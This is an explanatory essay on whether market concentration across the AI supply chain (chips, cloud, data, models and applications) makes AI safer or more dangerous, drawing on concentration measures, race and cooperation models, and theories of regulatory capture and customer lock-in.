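# Does concentration in the AI supply chain help or hurt safety?

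## The AI supply chain, how concentrated it is, and what safety means here

The AI supply chain is the set of organisations that supply chips, cloud computing, data, models and applications to one another and to users. Each stage is called a layer, and a layer's concentration is the degree to which a few companies do most of its business. Several layers are highly concentrated. People disagree about whether this makes AI safer or more dangerous. Some argue that when there are few suppliers, governments have fewer companies to watch and the companies can more easily agree to be careful. Critics answer that customers with no alternative lose their influence over suppliers, and that when everyone depends on the same few products, one fault can affect them all.

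### From the chip factory to the user

Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (an institution owned by central banks), divide the AI supply chain into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. Foundation models, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT, are large models that other firms can adapt to many purposes. The equipment for making chips forms a further layer, upstream of the hardware.

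One AI supply chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company that builds lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to make the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture chips designed by other companies, including Nvidia. Nvidia designs graphics processors, or GPUs, which can do the thousands of simultaneous calculations needed to train or run a large model. Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips, installs them in data centres and rents out their computing power through its cloud service, Azure, to customers including OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI predominantly uses Nvidia chips and reportedly rents most of its computing on long-term contracts, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI.

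Training data comes from a side branch of the chain, where OpenAI has relied on Scale AI to produce and label it. Further down the chain, IBM is building OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6, into the platform its consultants use to serve clients. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) includes both links in a dataset compiled from public documents. IBM is a deployer here, an organisation that uses a provider's model in its own product or work. A bank that hires IBM's consultants would be the end user, with six companies before it in the chain.

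The line is a simplification. Smaller, specialised cloud companies supply some of the computing power that Microsoft rents out, and the Chinese company ByteDance has used OpenAI's models under an Azure licence. Companies also invest in others further down the chain. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which has in turn committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services. ASML, at the upstream end, led a 2025 funding round that gave it about 11% of Mistral AI, a French model developer.

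### Shares of chips, clouds and models

Nvidia supplies about 60% of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Gambacorta and Shreeti put its share at over 90%, but for an earlier date and for the market in specialised chips such as GPUs. The newer figure is a share of computing power and counts rivals such as Google and Amazon, which design their own chips. The gap between the two figures therefore reflects different definitions as well as any change in the market, so it doesn't show that Nvidia's share fell by thirty points.

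*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports estimates of cloud computing market share by the analyst firm Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon Web Services held 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, compared with 29%, 20% and 13% a year earlier. Oracle and Alibaba held 4% each, SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI) held 3%, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, held 2%. These figures cover all cloud infrastructure, including a great deal of ordinary storage and business software unrelated to AI.

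To compare one layer with another, economists condense the shares into a single number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares. Suppose four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market. Then

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is 3.3 for a score of 3,000. Squaring the market shares gives larger firms more weight. The firm with 40% of the market contributes more than half of the 3,000 points, and the firm with 10% contributes one thirtieth.

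Synergy's cloud shares give an HHI of roughly 1,360, about the same as a market of seven equal firms. The three leaders contribute 1,293 of that, down from 1,410 a year earlier, so the cloud layer has become slightly less concentrated. The chip layer is more concentrated than a market of three equal firms, because Nvidia's three-fifths share alone contributes 3,600 to its HHI, whatever the remaining shares are.

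Chip ownership is a better guide to concentration in AI computing than general cloud revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch builds these rough estimates from earnings reports, analysts' figures and press coverage, and the 90% confidence intervals in its *AI Chip Sales* mostly span a factor of about two.

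Some leading AI developers use chips that other companies own. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Even counting rented chips, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's best guess. Much of the rest serves the cloud companies' own AI labs and other customers, and the systems that choose ads and posts at Google and Meta.

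Market shares are harder to measure for models. A developer may sell access directly, through a cloud or inside another company's product, and the sales may not appear separately in any company's accounts. Gambacorta and Shreeti cite a count of more than 300 foundation models but find only a handful of firms behind them, led by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They also report that ChatGPT had 60% of the chatbot market in 2024. That figure is two years old and covers one kind of application, so it doesn't measure shares of the model market in 2026.

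Open-weight models complicate the count further because much of their use doesn't appear in sales figures. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the models. A deployer can move such a model between clouds or onto its own machines, and the developer cannot take it back or raise its price. In the data of Cen and colleagues, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has 67 supply ties, while OpenAI has 311. That may undercount DeepSeek's users, since a company that downloads a model without signing a contract has little reason to issue a press release about it.

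This loosening does not extend below the model layer, because an open-weight model needs chips and a data centre like any other. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sketches four futures for the AI market, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. Developers lose much of their pricing power in the two futures with interchangeable models, while suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, but the reasoning fits the shares above, since entry looks easiest at the model layer, which depends on layers that are hard to enter.

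### Few firms, captive customers and firms in several layers

A high HHI means that a few firms hold most of a layer. It doesn't measure how easily their customers can leave, which depends on the switching cost, or what a customer loses in money, time, data or quality by changing provider. Lock-in occurs when this cost is too high for a customer to credibly threaten to leave. It can occur even in a crowded market. If fifty cloud companies each used incompatible software, the HHI would be very low, but every customer might still be locked in.

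Gambacorta and Shreeti describe lock-in at two layers of the supply chain. Cloud providers charge customers egress fees to move their data out, and the providers' proprietary software may not work elsewhere. Nvidia bundles its chips with CUDA, a programming platform that has become the industry standard, so a buyer who prefers another company's chips has to think about its code as well as its hardware.

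Lock-in can also change while the number of firms stays the same. When Gambacorta and Shreeti wrote, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft required it to use only Azure. By April 2026, one of the reports that Cen and colleagues collected described the partnership as "transactional, not exclusive", and OpenAI now rents from several cloud providers. Its bargaining position is quite different, though the same three companies still lead the cloud market.

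A related idea is contestability, which is how easily a new or smaller firm can win customers from the leaders. Anthropic and SpaceX both entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, which is some evidence that the cloud market is contestable. It is weak evidence that switching is easy, however, because total spending had grown by 55% in a year, and in a market growing that fast a newcomer can rely on new spending without taking any customers from Amazon. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation.

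Some firms also own several layers of the supply chain, which economists call vertical integration. Google is the clearest case. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which is largely why it held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. It runs the third-largest cloud, trains the Gemini models and uses them in its search engine. It also invests in Anthropic and rents computing power to it, while competing with it in models. An HHI calculated layer by layer doesn't capture these links, because it treats Google's chips, cloud and models as if they belonged to unrelated companies.

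Google's TPU systems, which compete with Nvidia's chips, contributed meaningfully to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter, according to Haranas (2026) in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on other outlets' reporting, adds that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and that Oracle will rent them out. If these plans go ahead, concentration in chips should fall, but Google, which already sells cloud services, models and applications, will also become a supplier to two of its competitors.

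Different problems also call for different remedies. Narechania, in *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain*, suggests subsidies for semiconductor plants where there are too few suppliers, interoperability standards to lower switching costs, and non-discrimination rules for firms that own several layers of the supply chain. Subsidising a second chipmaker would not help a deployer whose software works with only one model provider.

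### Counting ties between companies

Market shares describe one layer at a time. Cen and colleagues set out to map the relationships between layers. They started with 36 providers of foundation models, ranging from Google and OpenAI to much smaller firms. For each provider and each month from November 2022 to October 2026, their software searched Google for the provider's name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing", and saved the pages it could open. A language model then processed every page twice, extracting each pair of organisations with a relationship and classifying the relationship's type and direction.

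The researchers drew about 100,000 records from more than 13,000 documents. They merged different names for the same organisation, dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, and counted multiple reports of the same tie in the same month as one. The resulting network has 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. They checked 50 random records against the original pages. Forty-five were correct on all five points of comparison, one had the wrong status, and four could not be verified from the source, in some cases because the page no longer existed.

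The concentration results in the table cover only established ties between companies. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when every company has the same number of ties, to 1, when a single company has them all. The HHI here uses shares written as fractions, so 0.054 corresponds to 540 on the scale used above.

| Ties between companies | Companies | Held by the top 10% | Gini | HHI | Equal firms (1/HHI) |
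|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.835 | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 0.881 | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.873 | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.764 | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 0.780 | 0.012 | 83.1 |

The order of the layers agrees with the market shares, with chips and computing the most concentrated, but the levels need more careful interpretation. A tenth of 3,677 companies is still about 368 companies, and the 80% figure mostly reflects the many companies with very few ties each. The index of 540 also can't be compared with the 3,600 that Nvidia's market share alone contributes, because Cen and colleagues count ties and ignore their size. A small pilot project counts as much as a contract for billions of dollars. They expect that weighting by revenue would show higher concentration. Arithmetic supports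 this expectation, because every tie has two ends. If both ends count, even a company that took part in every tie would hold only half of the total, and with many partners its index would be little more than 0.25, or 2,500 on the scale used above.

The starting list of 36 providers also affects the result in two directions. Every search included the name of a listed provider, so the pages found are mostly about those companies, which would look like hubs even in an industry that had none. But search results were capped at the same monthly number for each provider, which probably understates how far Google or OpenAI stands above the smaller companies on the list. Publicized ties also count for more, because a tie is counted again in every month in which somebody reports it. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI appears in all 48 months. The searches were in English and missed private deals and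 most pages behind paywalls.

Cen and colleagues' claim that concentration is rising is the weakest part of their analysis. They cite three measures that trend roughly upward between December 2022 and June 2026: the Gini coefficient, the share of the top 10%, and 1/HHI. But by their own definition, a larger 1/HHI means a more equal distribution, so a rise in 1/HHI would mean that concentration fell by that measure.

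All three measures can rise together when many small companies join a network. Suppose a network has ten companies, two with 30% of the ties each and eight with 5% each. The top tenth is a single company with 30%, the Gini coefficient is 0.4, and 1/HHI is 5. The network then grows to a hundred companies, of which ten hold 8% each and the other ninety split the remaining 20% equally. The top tenth now holds 80% and the Gini coefficient has risen to 0.7, so the ties are distributed more unequally. But 1/HHI has also tripled, to about 15.5, because the leading companies are less dominant, with the largest share down from 30% to 8%.

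If the AI network developed along these lines, the top tenth of companies gained share, but the number of companies in that tenth also grew, and the few at the very top lost share. Market data are also mixed. The five largest American owners of AI computing power increased their share by eight percentage points in under two years, while the combined share of the three largest cloud providers slipped from 62% to 61% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The AI supply chain can reasonably be called concentrated, especially in chips, but the evidence that it is steadily becoming more so is mixed.

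### Four safety outcomes

Market structure affects safety indirectly, by changing what governments, developers and customers can do, rather than by determining whether a particular model behaves well. An argument that holds for one of these groups may fail for another. The two sides disagree mostly about four outcomes.

Effective oversight means a public authority or independent auditor can find out what a developer or provider is doing and make it change. The number of firms is at best one factor, since an inspector with only three companies to visit may still lack the expertise to understand them or the legal power to correct them. Large firms may also shape rules or enforcement to suit themselves, which is known as regulatory capture.

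Coordination on caution means that rival developers agree on a precaution, such as longer testing before a release, and keep to it even though any one of them could gain by breaking the agreement. Cloud and chatbot market shares matter little here compared with how many organisations, including those with few customers so far, could train a comparably capable model.

Accountability for harm requires that the people who suffer from a failure, or pay for it, can establish who caused it and penalize that company in court, through a regulator or by taking their business elsewhere. Long supply chains make it difficult to establish who caused a failure. If IBM's consultants give a bank bad advice with the help of OpenAI's model, the fault could lie in the training data, the model or IBM's adaptation of it, and the bank has a contract only with IBM. Cen and colleagues point to the "accountability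 horizon", an earlier term from Jennifer Cobbe and co-authors for how little a company can see of the chain beyond its own contractual partners. Lock-in also makes it harder for customers to take their business elsewhere.

Resilience to failure is the ability of services to keep working, or to recover quickly, when a component breaks or a supplier withdraws it. A concentrated layer is particularly exposed to common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables many systems at once because they share a component. Cen and colleagues looked for likely weak points by grouping organisations that share many partners into clusters, then counting each organisation's ties outside its own cluster. In compute and hardware, Nvidia has 165 of these ties and AMD, the runner-up, has 48. The leaders in models are much closer together, with 213 for OpenAI, 177 for Google and 168 for Anthropic. The damage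 a failure would do also depends on how quickly it takes effect. If Nvidia stopped deliveries, the chips already in data centres would keep running, whereas an outage at a company that hosts a model can stop every product built on that model within minutes.

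## Theory: why fewer AI developers might be safer

A developer is a company that trains AI models. There are four main arguments that having fewer developers would make AI safer. Developers with fewer rivals would have less reason to rush, and each would bear more of the cost of its own accidents. A small group could more easily keep an agreement to be careful, and governments would have fewer companies and data centres to inspect. Each argument depends on assumptions, some of which also imply new dangers.

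### Racing to be first

A team that fears losing a race may skip precautions to save time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

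A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ = 2, for example, the highest capability a team can draw adds 2 to its score, while giving up all precautions adds 1.

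In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have chosen the same s, and one considers lowering it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the winner's AI works with probability s, and the team then avoids the loss e that a rival's success would bring. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ. The cost is an extra danger of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams have no further reason to cut corners when the two are equal:

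se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en.

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. It rises with enmity because losing is worse for each team. It also rises with the number of teams. A team's recklessness harms it only if it wins, which is less likely in a larger field, while the temptation to be reckless, se/µ, doesn't depend on the number of rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

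| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

Knowing about capabilities adds risk because teams can tell when cutting back on safety would help them win. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking more risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level is limited to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. In this model, risk is always lowest when teams don't know any capabilities, even their own, but public knowledge isn't always worse than private knowledge. For example, with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own.

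Extra teams don't always add risk. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, then with µ = 2 and e = 0.5 the risk is zero for up to four teams and 20% for five. When µ is close to 0, teams take almost no precautions even with a single rival, so more rivals add little risk. Extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. In this case only weak teams skimp on precautions, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

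Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help. But their formulas represent a merger as the disappearance of a team, whereas merging companies can pool their researchers and chips, which may produce a closer race. The gap between the leading teams can matter more than the number of teams. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 3, 2 and 2, all the teams know these figures, and e = 1. The leader is ahead by 1 and can choose complete safety. If the two followers merge and reach 2.8, the lead and the leader's safety level both fall to 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 0 to 80%, although there is one team fewer.

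There is some evidence that people give in to the temptation the model describes. In the race experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development, even in the group facing the highest private risk. The three groups, 341 people in all, faced different levels of risk, so comparing them doesn't tell us whether more rivals would have made people more reckless.

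In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that competing firms may deploy too early when going first gives them an advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. They also show that competition can slow deployment, because firms may wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closer to the older result. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. But when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can make the outcome safer, because they have enough for both. Restricting everyone's computing power could therefore make the outcome less safe in a market that is already concentrated. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that governments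 might combine limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

### Sharing the cost of accidents

Even without a race, a developer may take too little care if others share the cost of its accidents. A serious accident at one company could frighten away customers or bring new restrictions for the whole industry. Suppose there are n equal developers, and an accident at any of them costs the industry L in total, which they share equally. A developer that makes an effort x reduces its own accident chance from 0.7 to 0.7 − x, at a cost of kx²/2, where k is a constant that sets how expensive care is. It can't affect its rivals' accidents, so it minimises the cost of its own:

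(0.7 − x) × L/n + kx²/2.

With n developers, a small increase in effort x saves a developer L/n per unit of effort and costs it kx per unit, so it raises x until the two are equal, at x = L/(nk). If L/k = 0.6, a lone developer chooses x = 0.6 and its accident chance falls to 0.1. With three developers, each chooses x = 0.2 and its accident chance falls only to 0.5.

With three developers, there are also three chances of an accident. If each has a 50% chance of an accident, and accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Even if all three made as much safety effort as the lone developer, reducing each one's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one accident would be 27%. This assumes that each of the three would then be as dangerous as the lone developer, which may be wrong if they run fewer or less capable systems.

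The law could restore the missing effort without reducing the number of developers. If each developer had to pay the full L for its own accidents, including its rivals' losses, it would minimise (0.7 − x)L + kx²/2 and choose x = L/k, whatever n is. This is a serious problem for the argument that fewer developers are safer, because developers take too little care when they don't pay the full L, and mergers are only one way to change that.

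However, full liability is hard to achieve, because a court has to trace the accident to the right company and the company has to be able to pay. If it would go bankrupt after paying a third of the loss L, it will only be as careful as one of three developers sharing that loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring developers of the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophic risks, so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions.

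A lone developer also ignores losses outside the industry. If outsiders lose a further D, the best effort for society is (L + D)/k, but the developer still chooses L/k unless someone makes it pay for D. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may not have enough reason to prevent them. Reducing the number of developers does little to fix this. For example, if L/k = 0.1 and D/k = 0.5, going from three developers to one lowers each developer's accident chance from 0.67 to 0.60, while the best level for society is 0.10.

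No court could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the developers themselves, and fear for their own survival may not make them careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms that gain by moving first and would all suffer from a catastrophe keep racing however large the potential loss. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

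*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines the race for a prize with shared losses. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. Working faster improves its chance of winning but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them. With N labs, each takes into account only 1/N of the danger its speed adds.

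Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over the whole period of development. Labs that acted as one would accept another month's delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. Each of three racing labs would require a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of this, 0.0025 comes from impatience, 0.005 from ignoring the other labs' share of the danger, and 0.075 from the wish to win the prize.

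In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These percentages aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the value of a head start so that three labs would race at an assumed speed. The finding that risk rises with more labs is more informative than the percentages, but it also partly depends on how much danger each new lab adds. The main example divides a given amount of danger among the labs. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount, labs can slow down as more join, although the total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

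The relative importance of the two causes of haste also depends on the chance of catastrophe. Gan removed the causes in both possible orders and averaged the results. Competition for the prize accounted for 65% of the extra risk from racing when the chance of catastrophe was 75%, but 44% when it was 25%. The rest came from labs ignoring the danger they posed to one another.

Gan also describes a way to slow the labs without removing any of them. If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, each lab's research would advance all of them equally, so none could get ahead. Each lab would then take into account all the danger it added and set the same pace as if all the labs acted as one. This is an ideal case, because real labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

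### Keeping an agreement to slow down

If racing leaves all developers worse off, they could agree to be more careful. A simple repeated game shows why this is easier for a small group. Suppose n equal firms agree to test their models for longer before release. While all of them keep the pact, they gain a total of G per period, or G/n each. A firm that secretly skips the tests reaches customers first and takes all of G for one period. The others then find out and abandon the pact, so nobody gains from it again.

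Let δ, the discount factor, be what a firm would pay today for a certain 1 in the next period. A patient firm has a δ close to 1. Keeping the pact for ever is worth

G/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = G/(n(1 − δ)),

and breaking it is worth G. The pact holds if G/(n(1 − δ)) is at least G, which means that δ must be at least 1 − 1/n. Two firms need a discount factor of 0.5, three need 0.67 and twenty need 0.95. A larger group needs more patience because each member's share of the benefits shrinks, while the reward for cheating stays the same.

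The same condition protects price-fixing. If G is the extra profit from a high price, and firms punish cheating by returning to price competition, the calculation is identical. Where developers can easily keep a safety pact, they can therefore also easily overcharge customers, and an agreement to delay new models might do both at once. Gan favours treating agreements about safety standards or the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

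Having few firms helps less if cheating is hard to detect. A period in the model lasts as long as it takes to discover cheating. If a firm values $1 next year at $0.90 today, up to ten firms can keep a pact when detection takes a year. If detection takes two years, the discount factor per period falls to 0.81, and the limit falls to five firms.

Having few developers also helps less if cheating brings a lasting advantage. Suppose a developer that breaks the pact wins a lead worth ten periods' total gains, or 10G. Three firms then need a discount factor of 0.97, which is higher than twenty firms need in the basic version. Such a lead is conceivable in AI. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes an "intelligence feedback loop" in which a lab uses its best models to develop the next ones and pulls further ahead of its rivals. If the lead becomes decisive, there may be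 no later round in which to punish the cheat, and the threat of punishment would then no longer deter cheating.

More detailed models also show that having only two firms doesn't guarantee restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Risk appears when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, the firms can keep racing and can't sustain a joint slowdown. If it is intermediate, they may race or show restraint, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, they can sustain restraint but not constant racing. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

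This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous because seeing a rival's strength can tempt a team to cut corners. But their teams choose once and can't respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms decides when to stop developing for good, and seeing its rival stop gives a firm a reason to stop too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they don't go beyond a definite limit, and this part of the argument extends to more than two firms. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain.

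Quick detection can also do harm when the firms don't fully trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival will never stop. At some intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news tempts each firm to wait until the other has stopped, which can destroy an agreement to stop together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news is faster still.

A pact that leaves out one of a few developers may achieve little. If one of Gan's three labs alone slows to the jointly best pace, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls only 27% as much as it would under a rule binding all three. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 covers more firms, but Gan points out that it provides for audits and doesn't limit speed.

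### Fewer places to inspect

A regulator with a fixed number of inspectors can examine three developers more closely than thirty. Chips also make developers easier to monitor, because a large training run needs many of them and they are easier to count than researchers or ideas. A regulator could ask chipmakers who buys their chips, find the data centres that hold large numbers of them, and require the owners to report big training runs. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so inspectors could start with their records.

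Monitoring developers through their chip use works only while dangerous models need a lot of computing power. If developers learn to train them with far fewer chips, some will escape notice. This method is also a reason to favor concentration among the companies that supply and own chips, but it doesn't require having few developers. A regulator could use records from Nvidia and the large cloud companies to monitor fifty developers who rent chips from those companies.

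Fewer developers also mean fewer sets of model weights, or trained parameters, to protect. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 5% with one developer, 14% with three and 64% with twenty. The advantage of having fewer developers is smaller if a lone developer attracts more attacks, or if it keeps copies in many data centres to serve its customers. It disappears for any model whose developer publishes the weights.

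Relying on a single developer is also risky, because that developer may be careless. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* proposes having one company at each stage of AI production, with no company controlling more than one stage. In its example, separate companies make the chips, write the operating systems, collect the data, train the basic models and adapt them to particular uses. Any of the five could slow the others down if it became alarmed, because they would have no other supplier or customer. If each independently had a 30% chance of being willing to do this, the chance that at least one would act is 83%, compared with 30% if a single company did everything.

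AI Impacts doesn't expect any one of the five to be able to stop development completely. Companies with so much power over one another could also use it for commercial ends, such as raising prices. The actual supply chain has also moved somewhat away from this arrangement. Google, for example, owns several layers, so it needs other companies' consent less than a developer that rents all its computing power does.

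### A regulator that depends on the firms

Oversight can also fail through regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation themselves, because a government can keep out their competitors. Mancur Olson had explained in 1965 why a small group with much at stake tends to organise better than a large one whose members each have little to lose. Suppose a weaker safety rule saves AI developers $3 billion in total and costs 300 million people $20 each, or $6 billion. Few of those people will campaign over $20. If there are three developers, each gains $1 billion and has a strong reason to lobby, whereas if there are twenty, each gains $150 million and may leave the lobbying to others.

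The shared-loss argument also applies to gains, because a developer that bears much of the industry's accident costs also collects much of the benefit from weak rules. Having few competitors helps firms keep a safety pact, but it will also help them keep a joint lobbying position.

Regulatory capture is hard to recognise from the rules companies ask for. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the profits of established firms. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may also support common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A developer that calls for strict licensing could have either motive, or both. It would be more informative to check whether a proposed rule would burden its supporters and whether a careful newcomer could meet it.

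A regulator may favour the firms even without lobbying, because it learns most of what it knows from them. The developers run the tests, hold the records and employ many of the people who understand the models. Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that the share of new AI doctorates going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, which leaves fewer experts for governments and universities to hire. If there are several developers, the regulator can at least compare their accounts, and may find that another has already done a test that one calls impossible. It cannot make that check on a single developer, and a threat to shut that developer down is hard to believe if hospitals and government offices depend on its models.

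*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that concentration may lead producers to take more account of accidents and misuse, because competition can push them to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. It also warns that concentration could bring higher prices, unequal economic power, regulatory capture and an economy that runs on one model or a few. It recommends keeping the market open to new firms while regulating the leading developers like public utilities, with standards for safety, reliability and equal access.

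By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra were describing fierce competition, with 16 labs whose models surpassed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of its rivals a year earlier. They still thought society might have to give up some of the benefits of competition if AI came to pose serious safety risks. Their public-utility approach needs a regulator with its own expertise, which is hardest to build when a few firms employ most of the experts. Keeping the market open would make the regulator less dependent on those firms, but each successful newcomer would add a competitor to the race.

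## Theory: how lock-in weakens accountability

A deployer whose provider becomes careless can either leave or stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in a 1970 book about how firms and other organisations recover from decline. The case that lock-in is dangerous starts from the idea that a complaint carries more weight if the customer can leave.

### Leaving and complaining

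Suppose a bank uses a provider's model to answer customers' questions, and the model's mistakes cost the bank $300,000 a year. The provider earns $500,000 a year from the contract and could fix the model for $200,000. A rival's model doesn't make these mistakes. The bank expects to need a model for three more years, so putting up with the mistakes would cost it $900,000.

If moving to the rival costs $100,000, the bank will leave unless the provider fixes the fault, so the provider will fix it to keep $1.5 million in profit. If moving costs $2 million, the bank will stay, and the provider can avoid spending $200,000 on the fix. The bank may complain just as loudly in both cases. Lock-in is a matter of degree, because even at $2 million the bank would leave over a fault that cost it more than about $667,000 a year.

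Lock-in may lead customers to complain more often while making each complaint easier to ignore. Hirschman (1980), reflecting on his earlier book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, considers firms that buy a specialised input from one of a few suppliers. Such a firm has often spent time and money teaching its supplier what it needs, and would have to do so again with a new one, so it has more reason to try complaining before it leaves. Hirschman also cites a survey in Columbus, Ohio, in which black residents were more likely than white residents of similar status, in similar areas, to try to improve their neighbourhood rather than move away. Housing segregation had made moving harder for them.

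Exit also has weaknesses. Customers may leave without telling the provider what went wrong. If several providers are equally bad, dissatisfied customers may switch between them, so that each provider gains as many as it loses. Hirschman thinks complaints are especially valuable when producers don't yet know how to meet a demand, as with day care for small children. AI fits this description fairly well, since developers often can't explain why a model failed and need detailed reports from the people who use it.

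### Bargains for new customers, high prices for captive ones

Switching costs give a provider power over its existing customers, and providers compete for that power in advance with introductory offers and price wars. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys the research on this pattern.

Suppose any provider spends $100 a year to serve a customer, and switching providers costs the customer $30. In the second year, the current provider can charge $130, because switching to a rival that charges $100 would also cost the customer $130 in total. Providers compete for this extra $30 by cutting their first-year price to $70. The customer pays $200 over the two years, the same as if switching were free.

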